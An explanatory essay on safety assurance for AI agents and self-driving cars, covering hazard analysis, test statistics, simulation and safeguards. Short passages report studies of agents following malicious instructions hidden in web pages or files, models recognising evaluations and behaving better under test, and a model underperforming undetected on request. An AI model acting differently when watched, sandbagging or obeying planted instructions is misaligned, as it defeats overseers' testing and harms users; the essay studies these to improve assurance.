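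The proposal's defenders also reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a strong point, and it also supports written safety cases. Their second reply is that an AI system can carry out a complicated, dangerous plan only if the world is predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because an agent could make good predictions with a model that people can't inspect, and it could also cause an accident without predicting anything well.

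### The cost of waiting

Withholding an agent also does harm if it would have been safer than the people it would replace. Waymo estimates that its taxis had about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles. Nobody has a formal proof that the taxis are safe, so a rule requiring one would have kept them off the road.

The proposal can be less strict than this. Dalrymple and colleagues accept either a proof or a limit on the probability of harm, and they regard a long driving record as the simplest kind of quantitative evidence, provided conditions stay the same. Ammann's plan includes specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. For a taxi, doing nothing means leaving the driving to people, so such a specification could account for the crashes the taxi prevents.

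How long to wait before using an agent should depend mainly on how bad its first serious failure could be. An operator can withdraw a small fleet of taxis after a few crashes. An agent that could help someone release a pathogen might do irreversible damage the first time its safeguards failed, with no earlier, smaller accidents to learn from. The case for withholding it is therefore much stronger than for the taxis. But its effects are also among the hardest to model and specify, so the wait could be very long. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally applies here too, which is why the fading prospect of an international agreement matters.

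### Tasks narrow enough for a guarantee

Some useful guarantees need only a small world model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computer chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area. A proof could show that the synthesiser refuses every sequence on a list, but biologists would still have to decide what belongs on it. The hardware needs protection too, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips.

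Ordinary software provides the best evidence that the approach can work. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers in a US military research programme, including on a crewed helicopter.

Developers can also use a learned system to write conventional code and deploy only that code, as Tegmark recommends. *The Singapore Consensus* illustrates the limits of this approach with a physicist who could program a method for steering a rocket but not the way they recognise their own mother. This approach therefore suits control and calculation better than vision.

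This approach suits a software agent that translates a company's old programs into a modern language. The agent would have to deliver each new program with a proof that it behaves the same as the old one and lacks certain security flaws. The company could run the agent on an isolated computer and reject any program whose proof failed the check. The company would not need to predict what the agent might do, but it would have to define "the same" carefully, since it might not want to keep the old program's bugs.

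## Can hazards be found before the agent acts?

Proofs, monitors, safety cases and tests mostly cover dangers that engineers have already thought of, so they work better when people find more hazards in advance.

System safety analysts think a structured search finds most of the hazards that matter. They argue that an aircraft has a limited set of commands and each can be unsafe in only four ways, so a team with enough time can check them all without knowing how the policy chooses commands. Sceptics reply that a trained policy finds its own ways of doing a task, which can create hazards the team never imagined and so could not list.

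### Dangerous actions and what triggers them

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) gives an example that seems to favour the sceptics. The paper sorts a learned component's hazardous outputs by whether the developers expected them and whether they were accurate. In reinforcement learning, an accurate output is one that maximises the reward. The most awkward outputs are both unexpected and accurate. In the paper's example, an uncrewed aircraft has learned that banking left is a good way to avoid a collision. It then meets a crewed aircraft head-on at close range, where the rules of the air require both to bank right. The pilot banks right and the uncrewed aircraft banks left, so they turn into each other's path even though no part has malfunctioned.

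An analyst could have listed this hazard, though. The rules of the air are public, and anyone who asked when a left turn would be dangerous would soon think of a head-on encounter. It is much harder to predict which encounters will make this policy turn left. The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different things. Analysts can list dangerous actions from what they know about the aircraft and its surroundings, but what triggers those actions depends on the policy, and finding the triggers usually requires running it.

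The XQ-58A test team planned for any command, so it did not need to know the triggers. Smith and colleagues expect developers to prevent many of the anticipated hazardous outputs during training and testing. For unanticipated ones, they would rely more on detecting and recovering from the problem during use.

### Searching a policy for its weak points

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens et al., 2026) combines STPA with experiments on the trained policy to look for triggers. Ordinary STPA examines one command at a time, which is hard when a neural network controls everything at once. RL-STPA instead divides the mission into phases and treats the main task of each phase as a single command.

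Their test case is a simulated quadrotor that delivers a package in a forest. It may fly at up to 15 m/s, and must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver the package within half a metre of its target. They list three hazards: coming too close to an obstacle, failing to reach the destination and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. The policy learned the whole mission in 20 million training steps. They then divided successful flights into three phases: take-off and cruise, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing.

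The team published results only for obstacle avoidance. For this task, the four forms of unsafe control action are failing to avoid an obstacle, dodging when nothing is there, dodging too late and not dodging hard enough. In each run, the drone starts a fixed distance from a tree and has to reach a point on the other side. The team then changes the conditions to see how the policy performs. The method also allows for sensor noise, delayed controls and fog, but the published results cover only wind and the arrangement of trees.

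| Wind | Success rate | 95% interval, assuming 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83–100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% | 83–100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% | 75–100% |
| 9 m/s | 55% | 32–77% |
| 18 m/s | 40% | 19–64% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues specify 20 runs each for still air and 9 m/s wind, and the other success rates are also consistent with 20 runs. With three trees close together and no wind, the drone succeeded 90% of the time. In the 9 m/s wind, it sometimes corrected too weakly and sometimes too strongly. The researchers conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, around obstacles that do not vary in size.

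The runs do not support this conclusion. A 95% success rate means that the drone failed about once in 20 attempts at the proposed limit. Its route goes through a forest, and if it had the same chance of failing at every tree, it would get past ten in a row only 60% of the time. The true failure rate could also be as high as 25%. Even the perfect score in still air is weak evidence, since a policy that failed at one tree in ten would have a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure. Twenty runs are enough to show that a 9 m/s wind is a serious problem, but too few to show that accidents are rare in lighter winds. The runs were also simulated, so they can't show how a real drone would handle gusts outdoors.

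The drone also came closer than 0.25 metres to the single tree in still air. This is the first hazard on the team's list, and it occurred in the easiest condition they tested, where the success rate was 100%. The analysis was useful here because the success rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

The team responded by penalising the drone for flying too close and by adding 3 million training steps at each level of wind. They left the results of this retraining to future work, so the paper does not show that the cycle of analysis and retraining makes a policy safer.

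Wind was on the team's list of perturbations from the start. The experiment gave a useful measure of how badly this known hazard affected the policy, but it did not uncover an unforeseen one. The team acknowledges that people still have to choose the phases and that the tests may miss rare cases.

### Guide words for learned components

Analysts can also use prompts to think of more possibilities. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team combines each part of a plant with guide words such as "no", "more" and "early". For example, the team might combine "no" with coolant flow and ask what would happen if the coolant stopped.

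In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) adapt this method for an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock. They apply guide words to the whole vehicle, to the development of the network and to the network's internal structure. They give some of the old words new meanings, so "less" refers to too little data instead of too little water. They also add words such as "incomplete" and "perturbed", the latter of which covers tampering by an attacker.

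| Level | Deviation | Possible result | Possible cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | No action | Erratic path | The camera sends no data | Add acoustic guidance |
| Development | Wrong label | Inaccurate predictions | People make mistakes when labelling | Check the labels |
| Inside the network | Wrong features extracted | Wrong outputs | Unsuitable settings | Use tools that help explain the network's behaviour |

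The lower two levels work well as a checklist of what can go wrong in machine learning, but people who train networks already know most of the entries. The project also used deep reinforcement learning to plan the vehicle's motion, but the published analysis covers only the vehicle's perception. The analysis therefore doesn't test whether analysts can use guide words to predict what a learned policy will do. Qi and colleagues accept that choosing guide words is subjective and that experts may use different words for the same cause.

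Hawkins's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* describes an automated lane-centring system that engineers analysed with both HAZOP and STPA. With HAZOP, they applied seven guide words to each of 24 functions and found 113 hazardous malfunctions. With STPA, they found more than 1,000 causal factors that could lead to unsafe control actions. One malfunction can have many causes, so the larger count doesn't show that STPA found more hazards. Hawkins warns that the last step of STPA, explaining how an unsafe action could come about, depends heavily on expertise and has no systematic procedure. Analysts would have to account for the peculiarities of a trained policy in this same step.

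Researchers have tried many times to improve STPA for learned systems, but they do not seem to have settled on one method yet. A 2023 survey covered 31 papers on using STPA with these systems and still found enough gaps to propose another version.

### Planning for unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, and it allows for manufacturers not knowing all of them. ISO (2022) attributes these hazards to a poor specification or to a system that does not perform well enough. For example, a working camera might be unable to make out a cyclist against a low sun.

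The standard divides driving scenarios into four classes by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the explicit treatment of unknown, unsafe scenarios as the standard's original contribution. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), makers have to evaluate the risk from known scenarios directly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. When a test reveals a new hazardous scenario, the maker can add it to the known ones and deal with it.

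Makers also have to consider whether the conditions that trigger a failure tend to coincide with particular scenarios. Suppose the sun is low during 5% of driving and a cyclist is crossing ahead during 2%. If these were independent, they would coincide 0.1% of the time. But people cycle to work in the early morning, so cyclists might be three times as common as usual when the sun is low. The two would then coincide 0.3% of the time, and an analyst who assumed independence would underestimate the exposure by a factor of three.

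The standard leaves the maker to work out how much risk remains. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard gives no figures for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios and instead suggests 16 methods of evaluating residual risk. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) makes a more serious objection. If there are very many rare triggers, a maker may never be able to afford to find enough of them, even if the vehicle handles every known hazard well.

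### Estimating what nobody has seen

ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes part of the standard's goal as making it unlikely enough that a vehicle will meet further unknown, unsafe scenarios. Statisticians can estimate a similar probability from past events, using a method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N

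Here N is the number of events so far, and n₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. Suppose a taxi operator has recorded 10,000 safety events, such as near misses and sudden stops, and sorted them into kinds. If 40 kinds have occurred only once, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%. The operator should expect about four new kinds in the next 1,000 events.

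This works because any event in the record, had it happened last, would have been new only if the record contained no other event of its kind. This is true of 40 of the 10,000 events.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **The future resembles the past.** The events must be independent and come from the same conditions. A new city, a new season or a software update could make the estimate too low.
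- **The operator records every event.** If a taxi doesn't detect a cyclist it nearly hit, the event may never enter the record.
- **The kinds are sensible and consistent.** If the operator puts every event involving a pedestrian into one kind, few kinds will occur only once and the estimate will be low. If it treats every event as unique, the estimate will be 100%.

Even when these assumptions hold, chance alone could easily make the estimate wrong by a third. The estimate also doesn't measure how severe the new kinds will be, so the 0.4% could consist of harmless stops or fatal crashes.

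The same 0.4% chance of a new kind can arise in very different situations. There might be 40 unseen kinds that each make up one event in 10,000. Another 30,000 events would then reveal about 38 of them, and the chance of a new kind would fall to about 0.02%. Or there might be 40,000 unseen kinds that each make up one event in 10 million. The same 30,000 events would then reveal only about 120 of them, and the chance would stay at about 0.4%. In this second case, the operator could not get a nearly complete list by testing. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* describes this problem. The operator's best protection would be safeguards that work whatever the trigger is, such as braking for any object in the road.

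An operator can make this estimate only after the agent has acted, but those actions can take place in simulation or on a closed track. The estimate then applies to the real world only to the extent that the test conditions resemble it.

### General-purpose models

Analysts of general-purpose models have no list of scenarios to start from. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) observes that developers' safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but describe no systematic way of finding hazards. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case pointed to a similar gap.

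Mylius applied STPA to a scheme other researchers had proposed for supervising an agent inside an AI company. He started from a given threat, listed losses and hazards, and drew a diagram of how people, monitoring software and the agent would control one another. He then worked through the ways each control action could be unsafe and examined four of these in detail. Many of the causes he found had little to do with the model's abilities. For example, managers might put off a shutdown because of a deadline, or nobody might check that a triggered safeguard had worked.

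These problems are plausible, and the original proposal did not state all of them, though it was only a sketch and was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found them. He also cites a pilot at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. According to Google, an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but Google made that judgement with hindsight.

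In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three real projects: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump controlled by reinforcement learning, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the basic steps worked for all three, with some changes. They counted losses such as privacy and creativity as well as injury, and they let a component's role depend on how it is used. For example, the sepsis system only advises doctors, but if a hospital requires them to follow the warnings, the system effectively controls them.

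Testing the model alone would have missed some of the hazards. For example, the sepsis model could pass an accuracy test and still contribute to a death if a doctor misunderstood its warning. The researchers also found that retraining, updates or wider use can change what a system does faster than its safeguards change, a cause that conventional STPA does not usually consider. For the image generators, they found "use of the platform" too vague to analyse, so they examined the making and publishing of a particular storyboard.

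Neither study shows that STPA finds most of the hazards of a general-purpose agent. Rismani and colleagues studied three systems, none of which was a software agent that acts through tools, and one person carried out most of the analysis. They recommend using several analysts with different backgrounds and comparing their lists.

Language models could greatly reduce the work this analysis takes. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that creates an entry for each of the four unsafe forms of every control action. A language model then has to fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. The completed table can still contain poor answers, and it will omit any control action that the model left out of the diagram.

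When the team ran the tool on its own design, two strong models together produced analyses that covered all eight of the tool's principles for governing such systems, while a weaker pair covered three. The instructions already contained these principles, so this tested thoroughness more than discovery. An apparent improvement in an earlier experiment also disappeared when the team repeated it under controlled conditions.

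### How to settle the disagreement

The best test would be to compare the hazards analysts predicted with later incidents. Before an agent's release, several teams would each spend the same time looking for hazards, some with STPA, some with HAZOP and some with unstructured discussion. They would deposit their lists with an independent body. After a year or two of use, people who had not seen the lists would describe the cause of each incident, and others would check whether each team had anticipated it. The FAA-sponsored trial of STPA was partly blind in a similar way.

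The lists would have to be specific. "The taxi hits a pedestrian" would match every such crash but would not help anyone prevent one. The judges could require each prediction to name the action and the circumstances. They could also count the predictions that never came true, so that a team could not win by listing everything. Language models could take part too, but only with incidents that happened after their training, since earlier ones might be in their training data.

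Driverless taxis would be a good place to start, because US operators already have to report crashes. Fifty incidents would be enough to tell a good method from a poor one. A team that had anticipated 45 of them would have a success rate of 90%, with a 95% interval of 78% to 97%. The judges should also score the most serious incidents separately, because if a team anticipated 45 of the 50 but missed the only three that killed someone, the result would support the sceptics.

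## How much can testing before deployment show?

After listing a hazard, an analyst still has to find out how often it will cause harm. The direct way is to run the agent many times and count the failures. This works well for common failures, but rare ones require a very large number of trials, and engineers disagree about how far better-designed tests can reduce that number.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

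Suppose an agent fails on each trial with probability p, whatever happened on the other trials. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p once this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

To claim with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below p, testers need about 3/p trials with no failures. For a rate of one in 1,000, that is about 3,000 trials. If the agent fails once, they need about 4.7/p trials, and if it fails twice, about 6.3/p. "95% confidence" means that an agent with a failure rate of p or worse would have had at most a 5% chance of a record this good.

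Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a single aircraft would have to fly for 3 billion hours without one, which would take more than 300,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers an even stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, the first failure would be expected after more than a million years of testing one copy of the system, or after 114 years of testing 10,000 copies at once.

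Butler and Finelli also considered developers who fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard for safety-related electronics, IEC 61508, recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

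Testing takes much less time for a system that makes few decisions. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run ten a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that the million years of testing fall to about 16 months. They doubt that this would help with aircraft, whose computers handle ten or more inputs a second. It could help with a software agent that approves a few payments a day.

Kalra and Paddock applied the rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the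 same fleet. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would support a similar claim about injuries.

Waymo's driverless taxis have since covered nearly that distance, but mostly after the company had opened to the public.

### Counting what was known before the test

Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles assumes that the driving record is the only evidence of safety. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, as saying that their conclusion is right under that assumption. But a manufacturer usually has other evidence, such as simulations and a verified backup system. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) show how to take this evidence into account in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

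In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a "prior", which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. When failures are rare, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify one in full detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what they can defend. For example, they might be 90% confident that a self-driving car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. They then use the prior that is least favourable to the car among all those that fit this statement.

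If there have been no deaths, that prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly the target rate and the other 10% just above the highest acceptable rate. The number of miles needed for 95% confidence is then

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

where θ is the assessor's initial confidence, ε is the target rate and p is the highest acceptable rate, here the human one. The 19 comes from the odds of 95 to 5. Zhao and colleagues give the first and last of these results, and the middle one follows from the same formula:

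| Initial confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

With an initial confidence of 95%, the formula gives zero miles. The reduction in test miles therefore comes entirely from the evidence behind θ, and a maker who overrates that evidence will test too little. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on how often similar systems with similar verification turned out to be safe. This is reasonable for a simple emergency brake, but a new kind of learned agent has few predecessors to count.

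With 90% initial confidence, a single death also raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. This is because the least favourable prior is now one in which a good car would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that this car is not a good one.

The method assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that the car stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says data from earlier versions of a learned component is probably unusable. The records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. If the log counts failures without giving their type, an assessor who tries to be cautious can still reach a dangerously optimistic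 conclusion. Even with a detailed log, when a car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out whether it would otherwise have crashed.

### Getting more from each trial

Most miles of driving are uneventful, so testers can save a lot of time by concentrating on the difficult moments. There are three main ways to do this.

The simplest test before deployment is a suite of scenarios. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one modelled on a human driving test. The suite covers skills such as following another car and responding when one cuts in, each at several levels of risk. It includes ordinary situations because a study cited in the paper found that over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

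Test suites work for software agents too. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank alongside the normal process. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A test scenario can expose a mistake like this in seconds. But testers can't turn a suite's passes and failures into a failure rate without knowing how often each scenario occurs in real use.

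Importance sampling does give a rate. Testers make dangerous events more common in simulation than in life, then correct for this by giving each failure a weight:

weight = probability of the events in real use / probability of the events in the test

Suppose a car cuts in sharply on one taxi trip in 10,000, and the taxi crashes in 1% of these cases. The true rate is then one crash per million trips, and testers simulating ordinary traffic would need 100 million trips to see about 100 crashes. If they instead make a car cut in on half of all trips, they will see about 100 crashes in 20,000 trips, which is 5,000 times fewer. To correct for the added cut-ins, they weight each crash by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, which is again one in a million.

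This method can underestimate the crash rate if the testers don't think to make one of the causes more common. Suppose the taxi also crashes on two trips per million because pedestrians step out from behind vans. Only 10,000 of the simulated trips have no sharp cut-in, so there is a 98% chance that none of them includes a pedestrian crash. The testers would then report one crash per million trips when the true rate is three. Statisticians call the method unbiased because the estimate would be right on average if many teams repeated the test. About one team in 50 would see a pedestrian crash and report a rate roughly 30 times too high, which would balance the low estimates from the others. But a team that runs the test once will probably report a rate that is too low.

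The third way is adaptive search, in which an algorithm uses the results so far to choose the next test. In adaptive stress testing, reinforcement learning controls the agent's surroundings, such as other cars and sensor noise. The algorithm gets a reward for making the agent fail, and a larger one if the events leading to the failure were likely. It can find combinations of events that people would not have thought to test, and developers can then fix the failures those events cause. It does not estimate how often failures happen, and it may miss some failures even when it finds none.

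Researchers at the University of Michigan combined these ideas by using reinforcement learning to train the simulated drivers around a test vehicle, after removing the long stretches in which everyone behaves responsibly. Mcity, the university's vehicle testing centre, says this preserved the moments that demand action, such as another driver running a red light. The team then tested a real automated vehicle in simulated traffic on highway and city tracks. The method sped up the evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. A factor of 1,000 would reduce 275 million miles to 275,000, which a small fleet could cover in a few weeks.

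### Whether the simulator is right

All these savings depend on the simulator being accurate. In the example above, if drivers cut in twice as often as the testers believe, cut-ins cause twice as many crashes as the testers estimate, and running more simulations would not reveal the error.

Testers therefore need to compare the simulated traffic with recordings of real drivers, including their speeds, the gaps they leave and how often they change lanes. Liu and colleagues build their traffic model from such recordings. Testers also need to run some of the same scenarios on a track to check that the simulated vehicle brakes and steers like the real one. The Michigan team avoided part of this problem by using a real vehicle with simulated traffic.

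These comparisons can catch large errors in a simulator but could miss moderate ones. Suppose the simulator predicts that the taxi will come too close to the other car in 20% of cut-ins. In 50 track runs, anything from 5 to 15 such cases would be consistent with that prediction. Testers cannot check the predicted crash rate this way, because a good vehicle would crash too rarely.

How accurate a simulator has to be depends on how close the result is to the safety standard. *TeraSim* (2025) reports about 6,000 simulated episodes with the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system. The simulated car crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. Even if the simulator overstated the crash rate by a factor of ten, this planner would still be unfit for the road. Testers would need a far more accurate simulator to approve a self-driving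 taxi that seems slightly safer than a human driver. The simulator also gave the planner the exact position of everything around the car, so the test could not include crashes caused by failing to see a pedestrian.

### Asking the same thing again

Software agents are cheaper to test than cars, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If each trial costs ten cents, the 3 million trials without a failure needed to claim a failure rate below one in a million would cost $300,000, which a large developer could afford. It is harder to make the trials a fair sample of what customers will ask for. A developer who ran one refund request three million times would learn almost nothing about how the agent handles other requests.

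Even small changes in wording can matter. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers ran every question six times, then calculated how often a model would be right on all 16 attempts if it tried each variant in a family four times.

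| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models, listed first, average 86% in the last column. If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 attempts right only about 61% of the time. The models do better because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time. An operator could catch some of the other errors by asking again and comparing answers, but that does not help with a question the model always gets wrong.

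A second model may not help either. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, although they rarely failed on the other three. Butler and Finelli raised a similar objection to running several separately written programs and taking a vote. The safety calculation for such a system depends on the programs failing independently, and nobody can show that they do at very low failure rates.

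Kelly and colleagues chose exam questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and they gave the models no tools, so the exam does not measure how often models fail in ordinary use. The people who tried the original version of each question got 91% right, so humans make occasional mistakes too. The results still show that a developer who tests one wording once can easily overestimate how dependable a model is.

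### When an average hides the worst failures

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied 15 models carrying out whole tasks. Some tasks involved research on the web, and others involved customer service for an airline, including refunds and changes to bookings. They ran each task five times, tried five rewordings and made some of the agents' tools fail on purpose. Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average over all tasks of

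(2s − 1)²

where s is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds on all five runs of a task scores 1, and so does one that fails on all five. Four successes out of five score only 0.36, and three score 0.04. By keeping consistency separate from accuracy, the measure distinguishes an agent with a few known weaknesses from one that fails unpredictably.

Overall reliability improved only slightly across two years of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. The agents coped well when a tool broke but handled reworded requests less well. Newer models broke the rules of the customer service tasks less often. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and severe violations were rare. The newest models in the study date from mid-2026, and later ones may be more consistent.

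Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time would still have an excellent average. Suppose one agent fails on 90 tasks in 1,000, and each failure costs $10 to fix. Another fails on only 30, but one of those failures destroys a database worth $1 million. The second agent scores higher, 97% against 91%, but does over 1,000 times as much damage. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), it is common for agents' failures to be mostly harmless, with a few catastrophic ones.

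Small benchmarks can't measure how often an agent commits rare, severe violations. The airline test had 50 tasks, but 24 contained errors, so the researchers used the other 26. Running each task five times gives 130 runs. If an agent committed no severe violation in any of them, the 3/p rule would put its rate below about 2.3%, which is far too weak a bound for an agent that issues refunds all day. The evidence is even weaker because many of the runs repeat the same task.

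Checking only whether an agent finished its task can miss unsafe behavior. In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) planted risks in office tasks, for example by hiding malicious instructions in a web page or an uploaded file. They tested 20 combinations of a language model and the software that runs it, in 6,560 runs. The agent did something unsafe in 68% of the runs, and in almost all of those it also produced the work the user had asked for, so a test that looked only at the finished work would have counted most of them as successes. The runs involved deliberate attacks, and each combination faced each case only once, so 68% is not a failure rate for everyday use.

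### When the agent recognises the test

Every calculation so far assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it does in use. Volkswagen deliberately violated this assumption with software that recognised official emissions tests and ran its diesel cars' full pollution controls only during those tests. Developers don't program language models to do this, but a model may learn during training to recognise tests, and may then behave differently in them.

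There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both found tests easier to spot when they involved an agent carrying out a task.

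A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for safety only if it changes the model's behaviour. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model often mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be under test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

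The size of the effect in current models is uncertain, since developers have replaced the models in both studies. Needham and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were looking at a test, but a model that can answer this question may never consider it while working. A model could also behave worse than usual in an artificial scenario if it treats the situation as a game. But a model could recognise a test without mentioning it, so evaluators who read its reasoning may underestimate the problem. GPT-6 Astra could do badly on tests without being detected when told to, but this does not show how often it would do so unprompted.

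Even if an agent recognises only some tests, its measured failure rate can be far too low. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one real task in 1,000, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its failure rate in testing is then one in 10,000. It has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure, compared with 5% if it recognised none of them. If it recognised every test, no number of trials would reveal the problem.

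Developers can make tests harder for an agent to recognise by copying real tasks, with their untidy files and half-finished conversations. They can also compare how the agent behaves in tests with how it behaves in real use. The most realistic test would run on live systems, where the agent could do real harm.

### Checking predictions against use

The best way to find out how much testing shows would be for developers to publish predicted failure rates before releasing an agent, and for an independent body to compare them with what happened. The predictions would include a rate for each type of failure, the range of error and the rules for counting. Few researchers study anything like this. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems, and only 14 were mainly about whether evidence remains valid over time.

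Suppose a developer predicts that its agent will delete the wrong file in two tasks per million. In the first 10 million tasks, the reviewers should find about 20 cases, and a count from 12 to 29 would fit the prediction. If they found 60, the tests had underestimated the failure rate by about two-thirds, perhaps because customers' tasks were harder or because the agent behaved better when it recognised a test. The reviewers could investigate the cause by replaying the failed tasks under test conditions. They would also have to search a random sample of ordinary tasks for unreported failures, which would otherwise make the agent look safer than it was.

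After many such predictions, regulators would know how far to trust each developer's tests. If the ranges were well-calibrated 95% intervals, about 19 in 20 should contain the true failure rate. A developer whose agents repeatedly failed three times as often as predicted would have to allow for that in its next safety case.

The method would take far too long for catastrophes that should happen once in a billion hours. Developers could instead predict how often their precursors occur, such as a monitor blocking a dangerous command. These are common enough to count within months, but a developer would still have to show how often one would lead to a disaster if the monitor failed.

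## Do limits, monitors and human supervisors hold in use?

Limits, monitors and human supervisors can stop an agent's dangerous command from leading to disaster. Advocates of runtime assurance argue that if these safeguards work, nobody needs to understand the agent fully. In theory, several imperfect safeguards can be very effective together. Suppose a test car's software fails to respond to one pedestrian in 1,000, a separate emergency brake misses one in ten of those, and the human operator misses one in ten of the rest. If the three fail independently, the car hits one pedestrian in 100,000. In practice, safeguards have had a mixed record since 2018, partly because their failures were not independent.

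### Supervisors with little to do

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its label for her switched between vehicle, bicycle and other. At each switch, the software treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path.

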